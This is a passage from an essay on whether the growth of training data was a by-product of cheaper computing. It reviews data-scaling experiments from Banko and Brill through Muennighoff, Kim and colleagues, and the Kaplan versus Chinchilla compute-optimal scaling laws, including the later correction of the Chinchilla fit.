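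For the by-product claim to be true, however, there only had to be enough text by the time computers were fast enough to learn from it, even if the amount of text grew more slowly than computing power. People had already been writing for several thousand years. The physicist Philip Morrison, in *Responses to How Much Information Is There In the World?*, recalled a private study that the president of Harvard commissioned in October 1945 because he feared that a nuclear war would destroy the world's libraries. The librarian who carried it out estimated that preserving what was in print in every language would take 2.5 billion printed pages. At 400 words a page, that is a trillion words, at a time when there were hardly any computers. Computers did not cause people to write those pages, but they made copying that much text almost free.

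### Standards, volunteers, advertising and public money

Licensing was one of several things besides hardware that affected how much of this writing became public and easy to copy. In 1993 CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the web, gave up its rights to the web software, so anybody could set up a site without paying or asking permission. Gopher, a rival system from the University of Minnesota, ran on the same computers and networks. The university announced that same year that it would charge some users for its server software, and many developers moved to the web.

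France had gone online a decade earlier with Minitel, whose simple terminals the telephone company lent out free. Millions of people used it, but it charged by the minute for most services, and the services had no links between them for a crawler to follow. Cheap terminals and a large audience were not enough to produce an open collection of text.

Wikipedia is an even closer comparison. Its founders first tried Nupedia, an online encyclopedia in which experts reviewed each article in several stages. Nupedia completed about two dozen articles in three years. In 2001 they opened a second site that anybody could edit, and within a year it had around 20,000 articles, under a licence that let anybody copy them. The price of computers had barely changed, so the faster growth came from the looser editing rules.

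Advertising paid for search engines and free hosting, so people could publish without running a server. Governments paid for CERN and much of the early internet, and the US National Science Foundation supported the Stanford research that led to Google. A 1996 US law protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. Without it, few companies would have risked hosting comments from millions of strangers.

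A defender of the by-product claim can answer that cheap hardware made every one of these possible. In 1985, the disks needed to store the Wikipedia text in GPT-3's training data would have cost more than $1 million, and few volunteers then had a computer at home. Advertisers pay only for an audience, and the audience came online because computers and connections became affordable. The failures also support this answer. When Nupedia stalled, its founders had a replacement running within a year, and when Gopher's owners asked for money, developers could already switch to the web. Because so many people had cheap computers, they could try one arrangement after another until something worked.

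Cheaper computing is a good explanation of why so much text went online, but it does not explain why outsiders could copy that text. Commercial services such as America Online might have kept most of the public inside closed networks, as Minitel did. People would probably have written just as much there, but only the networks' owners could have trained a model on it. Deep learning on text might then have depended on whether one or two companies took an interest. It would have come later or been more secretive, though I know of no reason to think it would have been impossible.

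### What the trends can't settle

Hilbert fitted an exponential curve to the growth of total storage and found that it accounted for more than 99% of the variation. However, he had data for only four years, and any two quantities that grow steadily will correlate closely. American university fees, for example, also rose steadily between 1986 and 2007, but they did not cause the growth in storage. The totals also depend on what is counted. Hilbert (2015) compared eight such studies in *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories* and found that they differed in scope and purpose.

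Periods when only one of the two trends changed are more informative. In the mid-1990s the web grew tenfold a year, while computing power at most doubled each year. Most of the web's growth must have come from people adopting a new standard on machines they already had or were about to buy anyway. After 2010, progress in disks slowed sharply, but training sets kept growing, from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens in 2020 to FineWeb's 15 trillion in 2024.

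Neither case rules out the claim that the growth of data was a by-product of cheaper computing, because hardware may matter only until it is cheap enough. Once a home computer could display a web page, the web could spread faster than computers improved. Once a few dollars bought enough disk space to hold a library, a slower fall in price made little difference to anyone collecting text. A forecaster in 1998 could reasonably have predicted from the price curves that hardware would reach both thresholds, but not whether the text people put online would be open to copying.

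## Experiments that change the amount of training data

Data and computing grew together in the history of deep learning, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Experimenters can change one and hold the other fixed. Since 2001 they have compared programs trained on small parts of a collection with programs trained on the whole. More recently they have used increasing amounts of computing on the same small collection. This second kind of experiment is the closest available test of whether faster computers would have been enough with the datasets of the 1990s.

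### A billion words for "then" and "than"

To improve a grammar checker at Microsoft, Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained programs to choose between words that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". They replaced each of these words with a marker, and the program had to guess from the neighbouring words which one the writer had used. The original text gave the answer, so nobody had to label the data.

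Earlier work on this problem had used less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion words from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and trained four simple programs on larger and larger portions of them. They left the programs unchanged and always tested them on the same million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the text grew tenfold, and was still rising at a billion words. With a thousand times more text, accuracy rose from 96.2% to 98.8% for "then" and "than", and from 81.8% to 90.2% for "among" and "between".

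Banko and Brill reported in a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, that the worst of five programs, when trained on about 20 million words, beat the best one trained on a million. The simplest program only remembered which word had appeared most often between the same two neighbours. It was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion, so comparisons on small collections had been a poor guide to which methods were worth pursuing.

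Processing more text also takes more computing, but the simplest program's whole improvement came from the additional text. Extra computing on its original million words would not have helped, because counting them twice would double every count and leave the same word with the highest count.

Banko and Brill then examined a sample of the mistakes that one program still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that had not appeared in the program's training text, so more text might have helped. In another 42%, the features the program used were not enough to determine the right answer, so more text would not have corrected the mistakes without a better method. For example, choosing between "your" and "you're" in "It's like you're king of the hill" requires analysing the structure of the sentence.

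Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found a similar limit in an even simpler task, estimating how common each word is. Many of their estimates stabilised within a billion words, but the estimates for some words never did. They concluded that researchers still had to pay attention to the statistical model.

The 2001 experiments also suggest that language researchers were short of data partly out of habit. Banko and Brill cited an estimate that the web held more than 500 billion words, yet the training collections used in papers at one specialist workshop had not grown between 1995 and 2000. Researchers compared methods on the same standard collections, and many tasks needed labels that raw text does not include. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of each word in a billion-word collection would take 1.5 million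 hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour. They thought better tools might reduce the cost to a few hundred thousand dollars.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) generalised from results of this kind, arguing that simple models with a lot of data beat more elaborate models with less, and that memorising is a good policy when there is enough data. It also argued that a trillion-word collection could serve as the basis of a complete model for certain tasks, if anyone knew how to extract the model from the data. Announcing the article on Google's research blog, Pereira (2009) urged his colleagues to stop acting as if their goal were to produce elegant theories.

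Their qualification about extraction mattered a great deal, because GPT-3 later learned far more from less text than Google's word-counting models had used. Preferring simple models made sense when programs could not benefit from more computing, but it stopped being good advice once networks could.

### Three hundred million photographs

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, pointed out that in computer vision too, most researchers still trained on ImageNet's million labelled photographs, although graphics cards had become steadily more powerful and networks larger since AlexNet. They used Google's JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images. A program had labelled the images using the text and links around them on the web and the behaviour of Google's users, and about 20% of the labels were wrong.

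Sun and colleagues trained networks on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full 300 million, then adapted each network to find and name objects in other photographs. The score, out of 100, rose by about the same amount each time they multiplied the number of images by a given factor, just as accuracy had in Banko and Brill's test. Larger networks also gained more from the extra images. Training on them instead of ImageNet raised the score by 3 points for a network with 152 layers and by 1.9 points for one with 50.

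The larger samples also used more computing, because each network made four passes through its sample. The network trained on 300 million images therefore took 30 times as many steps as the one trained on 10 million. Another set of results from Sun and colleagues is better for separating the effects of data and computing, because it includes ImageNet repeated many times.

| Training images | Passes | Training steps (millions) | Score |
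|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 million | 3 | 0.1 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet, 1.2 million | 12 | 0.4 | 27.4 |
| ImageNet, 1.2 million | 150 | 5 | 34.5 |
| JFT, 300 million | 1.3 | 12 | 35.0 |
| JFT, 300 million | 4 | 36 | 36.8 |

Repeating ImageNet 150 times raised the score by 12 points without any new photographs. With 250 times as many images and more than twice as many steps, the score was only half a point higher, and most of the remaining gain came from training for longer on the large collection. This suggests that computing could replace many photographs once there were a million good ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger collection, since Sun and colleagues based their training settings on experience with a million images and could not search for better ones because four passes already took two months on 50 graphics cards.

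*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) describes a cleaner test, in which researchers replaced JFT-300M with a version containing nearly 3 billion images and changed nothing else. The network trained on the larger version did better, even before it had processed 300 million images. Neither network had seen any image twice by then, so the number of images in the dataset can't explain the early lead. The larger dataset must also have differed in its content or labels.

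Paid workers labelled ImageNet, but by 2017 Google could produce hundreds of millions of tolerable labels for JFT from its search business, without hiring anyone to look at each picture. A neural network could learn well from them despite the errors. Such labels are much closer to a by-product of cheap computing and computer networks. However, they came too late to help AlexNet, and they depended on what people had written around their pictures and which search results users chose.

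### The shape of the learning curve

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu looked for a rule to predict the improvement from more data. They ran experiments in four fields: translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They drew random samples from each training set, starting at about a thousandth of the whole and doubling the size each time. For each sample, they searched for the best-performing network size and measured that network's error on examples it had not seen. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-card time.

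In all four fields, the error followed a power law over much of the range:

error = α × *m*^β

Here *m* is the number of training examples, α depends on the task and the method, and β is a negative number that determines how steeply the error falls. Theory had predicted a β of −0.5 or −1. Hestness and colleagues found values between −0.07 and −0.35, so real tasks need far more data than the theory implied. Halving the error takes about 7 times as much data when β is −0.35, and about 20,000 times as much when it is −0.07. For translation they measured −0.128, so halving the error takes about 225 times as many translated sentences.

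Banko and Brill's figures fit this range. A thousandfold increase in text cut their error by about two-thirds for "then" and "than" and by nearly half for "among" and "between", which gives β of about −0.16 and −0.09. Two points are too few to establish a curve, but counting programs from 2001 and neural networks from 2017 improved at similar rates.

Better network designs lowered the error at every amount of data but did not make the curve steeper, so a better design has the same effect as multiplying the training data by a constant. In translation, a design that cuts the error by 10% has the same effect as using about 2.3 times as much data. The network also had to grow with the data, though more slowly. When Hestness and colleagues kept a translation network at one size, its error levelled off as they added more sentences.

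*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), which builds on these results, finds that language needs more data than other fields because its error falls most slowly as data is added. With very few examples, a network does little better than guessing. Even with unlimited data, some error remains because the right answer is partly a matter of chance.

The range of exponents also gives a rough estimate of how AlexNet would have done with fewer photographs. If β for its task lay between −0.07 and −0.35, training on a tenth of the photographs would have raised its error rate from 16.4% to between 19% and 37%. The runner-up, which had all the photographs, had an error rate of 26.2%. So with 120,000 photographs the Toronto team might still have won or might have lost badly, though the older methods would also have done worse with the smaller set.

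Such estimates depend on the power law holding outside the measured range. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, notes that most studies of deep networks fit a power law by eye or without testing other formulas, and calls the power law no more than a good candidate. The power law also appears only when researchers tune the network separately for each amount of data.

### Reading the same text again

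Developers with spare computing power can train a model on the same examples more than once. Le Cun's digit reader and AlexNet were both trained this way, but developers of large language models had usually made only one pass through their data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the value of further passes. They trained more than 400 models, with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, on web text for up to 1,500 passes.

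"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" reports a set of runs that held computation and model size fixed and varied the amount of distinct text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made a single pass over 178 billion tokens. Another of the same size made four passes over 44 billion, so it processed almost the same number of tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher. Scores on 19 language tasks showed no significant difference up to about four passes.

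To describe what happens after that, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that a text loses a constant fraction of its value each time the model repeats it. If the fraction is 6%, the second pass is worth 94% as much as the first, the third is worth 94% of that, and so on. Adding up all the passes gives a sum that approaches a limit. They replaced the sum with a smooth approximation:

*D′* = *U* + *U* × *R\** × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R\**))

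*U* is the number of distinct tokens, and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. *D′* is the number of fresh tokens that would have been as useful as the repeated data. *R\** sets how quickly repeated tokens lose value, and fitting 182 of the runs gave an estimate of 15.4.

For the model that was trained on 44 billion tokens four times, *R* is 3, and 3 divided by 15.4 is 0.195. The expression in brackets is 0.177, so *D′* is 44 + 44 × 15.4 × 0.177, or about 164 billion. The model processed 176 billion tokens in total, which was worth as much as 164 billion fresh ones, and the difference grows with more passes.

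| Passes through the text | Worth in fresh text (multiples of the collection) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 64 | 16.1 |
| unlimited | 16.4 |

According to this formula, repeating a collection can never be more useful than having about 16 times as much distinct text. Enlarging the network also helps, but the benefit fades even sooner. Muennighoff and colleagues use a second formula of the same form for parameters beyond the number that suits the amount of text, with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4. They therefore recommend using extra computing for more passes through the text before adding more parameters. In a test with 25 billion distinct tokens, a model that followed this advice had a lower loss than a model 37% larger trained with the same amount of computing.

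The benefit of repeating data is clearest in their smallest experiments, which used only 100 million tokens. The Chinchilla formula, the usual rule for matching a network's size to the amount of text, would call for about 7 million parameters and a single pass through the data. They got the best results with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes, which cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times as much computing.

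"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" also reports experiments that used code to make up for a shortage of text. A model with 4.2 billion parameters did just as well on language tasks when Python programs replaced up to half of its training text. The paper estimates that doubling a dataset by adding code, then training on all of it four times, should be about as good as having eight times as much text. People still have to write the code, so this method substitutes one kind of human data for another.

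The formula assumes that extra passes over the text can become useless but never harmful, which makes it less reliable for predicting what unlimited computing could achieve. In practice, the loss of some models began to rise after many passes because they were memorising the text. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded such runs where they could identify them, and suggested that appropriate constraints on the network would prevent the rise.

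### What unlimited computing gets from 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) took up that suggestion in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computing. They first repeated the text and enlarged the network in the usual way, but both eventually raised the loss. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the lowest loss with this approach was 3.75.

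They then strengthened weight decay, a technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The network can then keep a parameter large only if the examples keep pushing it up, which makes memorising harder. Developers usually copy a setting of 0.1 from earlier models. The best setting for the largest networks here was 3.2, about 30 times stronger, and with careful tuning larger networks did better again. The losses followed a simple formula, with *N* in billions of parameters:

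loss = 0.05 / *N*^1.02 + 3.43

At 1.4 billion parameters this gives 3.47. An infinitely large network would reach 3.43, so the 1.4-billion-parameter network already had nearly all the benefit of size.

To get the loss below 3.43, Kim and colleagues trained several networks on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Three networks of 300 million parameters did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. One explanation is that each network learns only some of the useful patterns in the text, and different networks learn different ones. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size was 3.17.

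When the loss falls from 3.75 to 3.17, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 2.4% to 4.2%. Kim and colleagues also worked out how much more text the usual method would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Worth in text for the usual method |
|---|---|---|
| usual method, best settings | 3.75 | 1 |
| strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.3 times |
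| unlimited networks of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.2 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best combination they trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, had the same effect as 3.75 times as much text. They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the advantage stayed about the same. If that continues, extra computing multiplies the effective size of a dataset by a constant, much as better designs did for Hestness and colleagues.

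Kim and colleagues estimated that with unlimited text the loss would fall to about 1.9 for all three methods. Unlimited computing on 200 million tokens would therefore close about a third of the gap between the usual method's loss and the loss with unlimited text. The estimate of 1.9 could easily be wrong, because it is based on only four dataset sizes, the largest less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3's training data. But even if the error is large, closing most of the gap would still take new text.

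Banko and Brill had tested a similar idea in 2001 by letting three of their programs vote. Voting helped with very small collections, added little beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest ones. This result conflicts with the prediction that the advantage persists as the amount of text grows. The two cases may not be comparable, since Banko and Brill's programs were of different kinds and some were much worse than others, but the conflict is a reason to test larger collections.

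Another way to get more from a small collection of text is to train a model to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Diffusion language models learn this way. The tokens are hidden at random anywhere in a passage, so the model has different ones to fill in each time it returns to the same text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), by Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compares diffusion models with next-token models on repeated text. The next-token models led at first, then stopped improving and began to overfit. The diffusion models kept improving and eventually overtook them, but needed considerably more computation.

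A reply a few months later, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), traces most of this advantage to the hidden tokens. Ordinary language models did as well as diffusion models or better on repeated text when the researchers added similar random disturbances and used weight decay. AlexNet's altered photographs and dropout worked on the same principle. If the reply is right, the gain from diffusion and the gain that Kim and colleagues measured come partly from the same source, so a developer can't expect to multiply them together.

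### Training on a model's own output

A language model can generate as much text as its owner will pay for. If that text were as good for training as human writing, developers could use computing power to produce more data, and the limits above would hardly matter. One objection is that a model can only pass on what it learned from its own training text. It also makes mistakes, which a model trained on its output will learn.

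In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on the output of the previous one. Over several generations the text became less varied and then degenerated, with rare words and facts disappearing first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this happens when each generation's text replaces the human text. When they kept the human text and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. A model can avoid collapse without improving, and Kim and colleagues point out that the comparisons in the reply held neither computing nor the amount of data equal.

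Kim and colleagues ran a controlled test of mixing real and generated text, using their 200 million tokens as the real text. They trained a network of 300 million parameters, had it generate text without a prompt, and trained a new network of the same size on both kinds of text. The new network was better than the first, and about as good as an infinitely large network trained on the real text alone. The generated text holds no new information about the world, so the improvement probably came from combining what the first network had learned from the real text with what the new network learned from it. The new network would then behave like a pair of networks with averaged predictions.

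They also used generated text to reduce the compute needed to run the method. Eight networks generated text together, and a single network trained on that text and the real tokens kept 83% of their advantage. In both cases, the generated text helped a network make fuller use of the 200 million real tokens but did not get it past the limit of 3.17.

Banko and Brill had already found the limits of machine-made data in 2001, although their text was real and only the labels came from programs. They trained ten copies of a program on varied samples of a million correctly labelled words. The copies then labelled the rest of the billion-word collection, and Banko and Brill added to the training data only the cases to which all ten gave the same label.

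| Training data | "then" / "than" | "among" / "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words, correct labels | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| plus 10 million, machine labels | 96.2% | 83.4% |
| plus 100 million, machine labels | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| plus 500 million, machine labels | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words, correct labels | 98.8% | 90.2% |

Accuracy rose a little and then fell. The easy cases on which all ten agreed were not typical of the language, and they distorted the training set more as their number grew. When Banko and Brill accepted every machine label instead, accuracy at 500 million words dropped to 76% for the first pair and 53% for the second, barely better than chance. Selection prevented a collapse then, as keeping the real data does now, but it was a poor substitute for correct labels.

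### The text collections of the 1990s on an unlimited computer

These results can be used to estimate what a 1990s researcher with unlimited computing power could have done. The standard collection of British English held 100 million words, or roughly 130 million tokens. Under the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, repetition could make it equivalent to at most 16.4 times as much new text, or about 2 billion tokens. The methods of Kim and colleagues might multiply that by five, to 11 billion. This estimate is generous, because Kim and colleagues' networks began to overfit long before they reached the formula's limit. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, about 27 times as many. The estimate is closer to the size of GPT-2's training set, which was a smaller version of the 19-billion-token WebText2.

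A computer of limited speed would also have been enough. Muennighoff and colleagues got their best results from 100 million tokens with about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a machine running at Moravec's figure for the brain would complete in three or four days. Training the five large networks of Kim and colleagues, at 16 passes each, would take it about two weeks. After that, more computation would have gained almost nothing from a collection of that size, and the machine's owner would have had to look for more text. The web held plenty by then, so the shortage was only in what researchers had collected.

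Extra computing has a better chance of making up for a shortage of data in image recognition, since training for 150 passes through ImageNet gave results close to those from one pass through a collection 250 times larger. But Sun and colleagues never trained on fewer than a million images, far more than the collections of the 1990s contained.

These figures measure present methods and may be poor evidence of what is possible. A person learns a language from at most a few billion words, and usually far fewer, although people also see and touch the things the words refer to. Some future method may learn much more from 100 million words. Hestness and colleagues found that improved designs left the slope of the learning curve unchanged, which is evidence that such a method won't come soon, but they tested only the designs of their time.

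Some methods of stretching data are old. Le Cun trained on the same digits repeatedly in 1989, and in 1996 statisticians described averaging the votes of programs trained on varied samples. But the transformer dates from 2017, and developers of language models were still copying a weight-decay setting 30 times too weak for this purpose when Kim and colleagues tested it in 2025. Researchers had little reason to work on such methods while fresh text was free. A forecaster in 1998 who expected computing to make up for small collections would have had to count on these inventions as well as cheaper chips. Even then, the gain would have been equivalent to having perhaps 80 times as much text, whereas GPT-3 used more than 2,000 times as much.

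## The Chinchilla result: how much data a given amount of computing needs

A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. The best balance between model size and amount of text determines how much extra text each increase in computing requires, and therefore how fast data would have had to grow to keep up with the computing trends that Moravec and Bostrom extrapolated.

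### Advice to build bigger models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that "big models may be more important than big data". They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of OpenAI's WebText2 collection. They found that, for training compute *C*, the best model size grew in proportion to *C*^0.73 and the number of tokens in proportion to *C*^0.27. A developer with ten times as much computing should therefore make the model about five times as large but use only about twice as much text.

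If that was right, leaving data out did little harm to the hardware forecasts. When computing doubles every 18 months, the data needed, which grows as *C*^0.27, doubles only every five and a half years.

However, Kaplan and colleagues noticed a contradiction in their own results. One formula predicted the loss that a given amount of computing could reach, and another predicted the loss that a given amount of text could reach. Because the recommended amount of text grew so slowly with computing, the first formula eventually gave a lower loss than the second allowed. This happened at roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, less than three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 later that year, though Kaplan's team thought this figure uncertain by a factor of ten. They suggested that their laws would fail by then, or perhaps that a model of that size would have learned all the reliable information in text. Their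 measurements of overfitting also implied that the text should grow as *C*^0.54, an exponent twice the one they recommended and much closer to later estimates.

Developers followed the main recommendation, which helps explain why OpenAI left so much of its filtered web text unused. The recommendation influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). By 2021 the largest models had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but were trained on no more text.

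| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

### Three estimates and a test

DeepMind built Chinchilla, the last model in the table, to test a different recommendation. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues had trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split from the results.

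The Chinchilla researchers estimated the best model size for a given amount of computing in three ways. First, they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, recorded the loss throughout, and picked out the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of computing. Second, they fixed nine amounts of computing, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and used each one to train models of many different sizes. A model that is too small can't make full use of the text, and one that is too large uses up the computing before it has been trained on enough text, so plotting loss against size gives a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Third, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all the models.

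The best model size grew with the amount of computing, *C*, as *C*^0.50, *C*^0.49 and *C*^0.46 under the three methods, and the number of tokens as *C*^0.50, *C*^0.51 and *C*^0.54. So when a developer doubles the size of a model, the amount of training text should roughly double too. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the second method on the C4 web collection and on computer code, and got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53 for model size.

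By these estimates, a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters would have made better use of the computing that trained Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's size, and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On another set of 62 tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. Because it was smaller, running it took about a quarter as much computing.

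This comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla used a better version of the training procedure and a slightly different tokenizer, and by the usual rule of thumb its training took about 17% more computing. Because it trained on four times as much text, it was also more likely to have already seen some of the test material. DeepMind had only these two large models to compare. But Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a smaller, fairer test with 10²¹ operations. They trained one model of about the size that Kaplan's formula recommended, 4.7 billion parameters, and one of the size they recommended, 2.8 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

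### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from Kaplan's results to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan's team used a single schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, so the rate had hardly fallen when they measured a model after a few billion tokens. This made short training runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

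Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs and found that it accounted for little of the gap. They first reproduced Kaplan's procedure on models of up to 901 million parameters, then corrected it in stages. These are their results for RefinedWeb, with the growth in text that each exponent implies.

| Procedure | Exponent for model size | Text needed for ten times the computing |
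|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.84 | 1.5 times |
| also counting the last layer's computing | 0.71 | 2.0 times |
| also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 2.5 times |
| also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 2.7 times |
| tuning the settings for each model size instead, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 3.2 times |

The exponent of 0.84 is close to Kaplan's raw result of 0.88. His team then adjusted for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates, and got 0.73.

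A language model's last layer turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out of their count of computing, which understated the total by about 10% for the larger models in Porian's tests and about 90% for the smallest. The team's warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the best total training time for the smallest models. These models therefore needed more text than they should have, so the amount of text needed appeared to grow slowly as computing increased. The large fixed batch size caused a similar problem, because small models finished after a few hundred updates.

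Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion in another way. Kaplan's team had not counted the vocabulary parameters, which make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters but a negligible share of a very large one. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula for the loss to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used. When they left out the vocabulary parameters, the exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with all the parameters counted and 0.74 without the vocabulary parameters.

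The two explanations overlap, since the last layer belongs to the part of the model that handles the vocabulary. According to both, Kaplan's errors were worst in the smallest models and distorted the trend that his team extrapolated to large ones. Porian's experiments were also small, but they produced the same result as Hoffmann's much larger ones once the settings suited each model, so the newer exponent is unlikely to be another accident of small experiments.

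### Deriving the best split

Hoffmann's third method used this formula for the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having a finite amount of text. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

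Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*. For a fixed budget, choosing *N* therefore also fixes *D*, at *C*/(6*N*). Putting this into the formula gives

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*(6*N*/*C*)^β

As *N* grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to *N* is zero:

−α*A*/*N*^(α+1) + β*B*(6/*C*)^β × *N*^(β−1) = 0

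Multiplying by *N* and putting *D* back in gives a simpler condition:

α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

A model 1% larger has a size penalty about α% smaller, but the budget then covers 1% fewer tokens, so the data penalty is about β% larger. At the best split these two changes cancel. Solving for *N* and *D* gives

*N* = *G*(*C*/6)^(β/(α+β)) and *D* = (1/*G*)(*C*/6)^(α/(α+β))

where *G* = (α*A*/β*B*)^(1/(α+β)). The two exponents always add up to one. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so parameters and tokens each grow as the square root of computing.

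### A mistake in the fit

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published did not agree with the results of their other two methods. They implied that the best model for Gopher's computing budget had only 40 billion parameters and needed about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from one of the original paper's charts, where each point's position gave the model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. They recovered 240 usable points and refitted the same formula.

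| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The DeepMind team confirmed that they had averaged the errors over all the training runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that their fitting program stopped too early. This also made their estimates look far too precise. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such narrow margins of error would have required about 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind paper also rounded β to 0.28, which overstates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run.

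With the corrected constants, the formula for the best split gives about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens for Chinchilla's budget, close to what DeepMind chose. It also shows that Gopher had too many parameters and too little training data for its budget.

| Model | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

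Limited training data added more than twice as much to Gopher's loss as limited size did, so a smaller model trained on more text would have achieved a lower loss with the same computing. Gopher and Chinchilla differed only slightly in total loss but much more in exam scores. Some of the gap in scores may come from other differences between the models, but small changes in loss can also accompany large changes in what a model can do.

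### Twenty tokens per parameter

Developers usually simplify this to a rule of 20 tokens per parameter. If *D* is 20*N*, then *C* is 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², so *N* is the square root of *C*/120. A budget of 10²⁵ operations suits a model with 289 billion parameters and about 5.8 trillion tokens. A budget 50 times larger, 5 × 10²⁶, suits 2 trillion parameters and about 41 trillion tokens. For GPT-3's budget, the rule gives about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, more than three times as many tokens as OpenAI used.

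The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is uncertain at large scales, where few people can afford to test it. Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 was consistent with their fit at 10²⁶ operations or more. For a fixed amount of computing, the amount of text varies only with the square root of this ratio, so the range for 5 × 10²⁶ operations is 18 to 58 trillion tokens.

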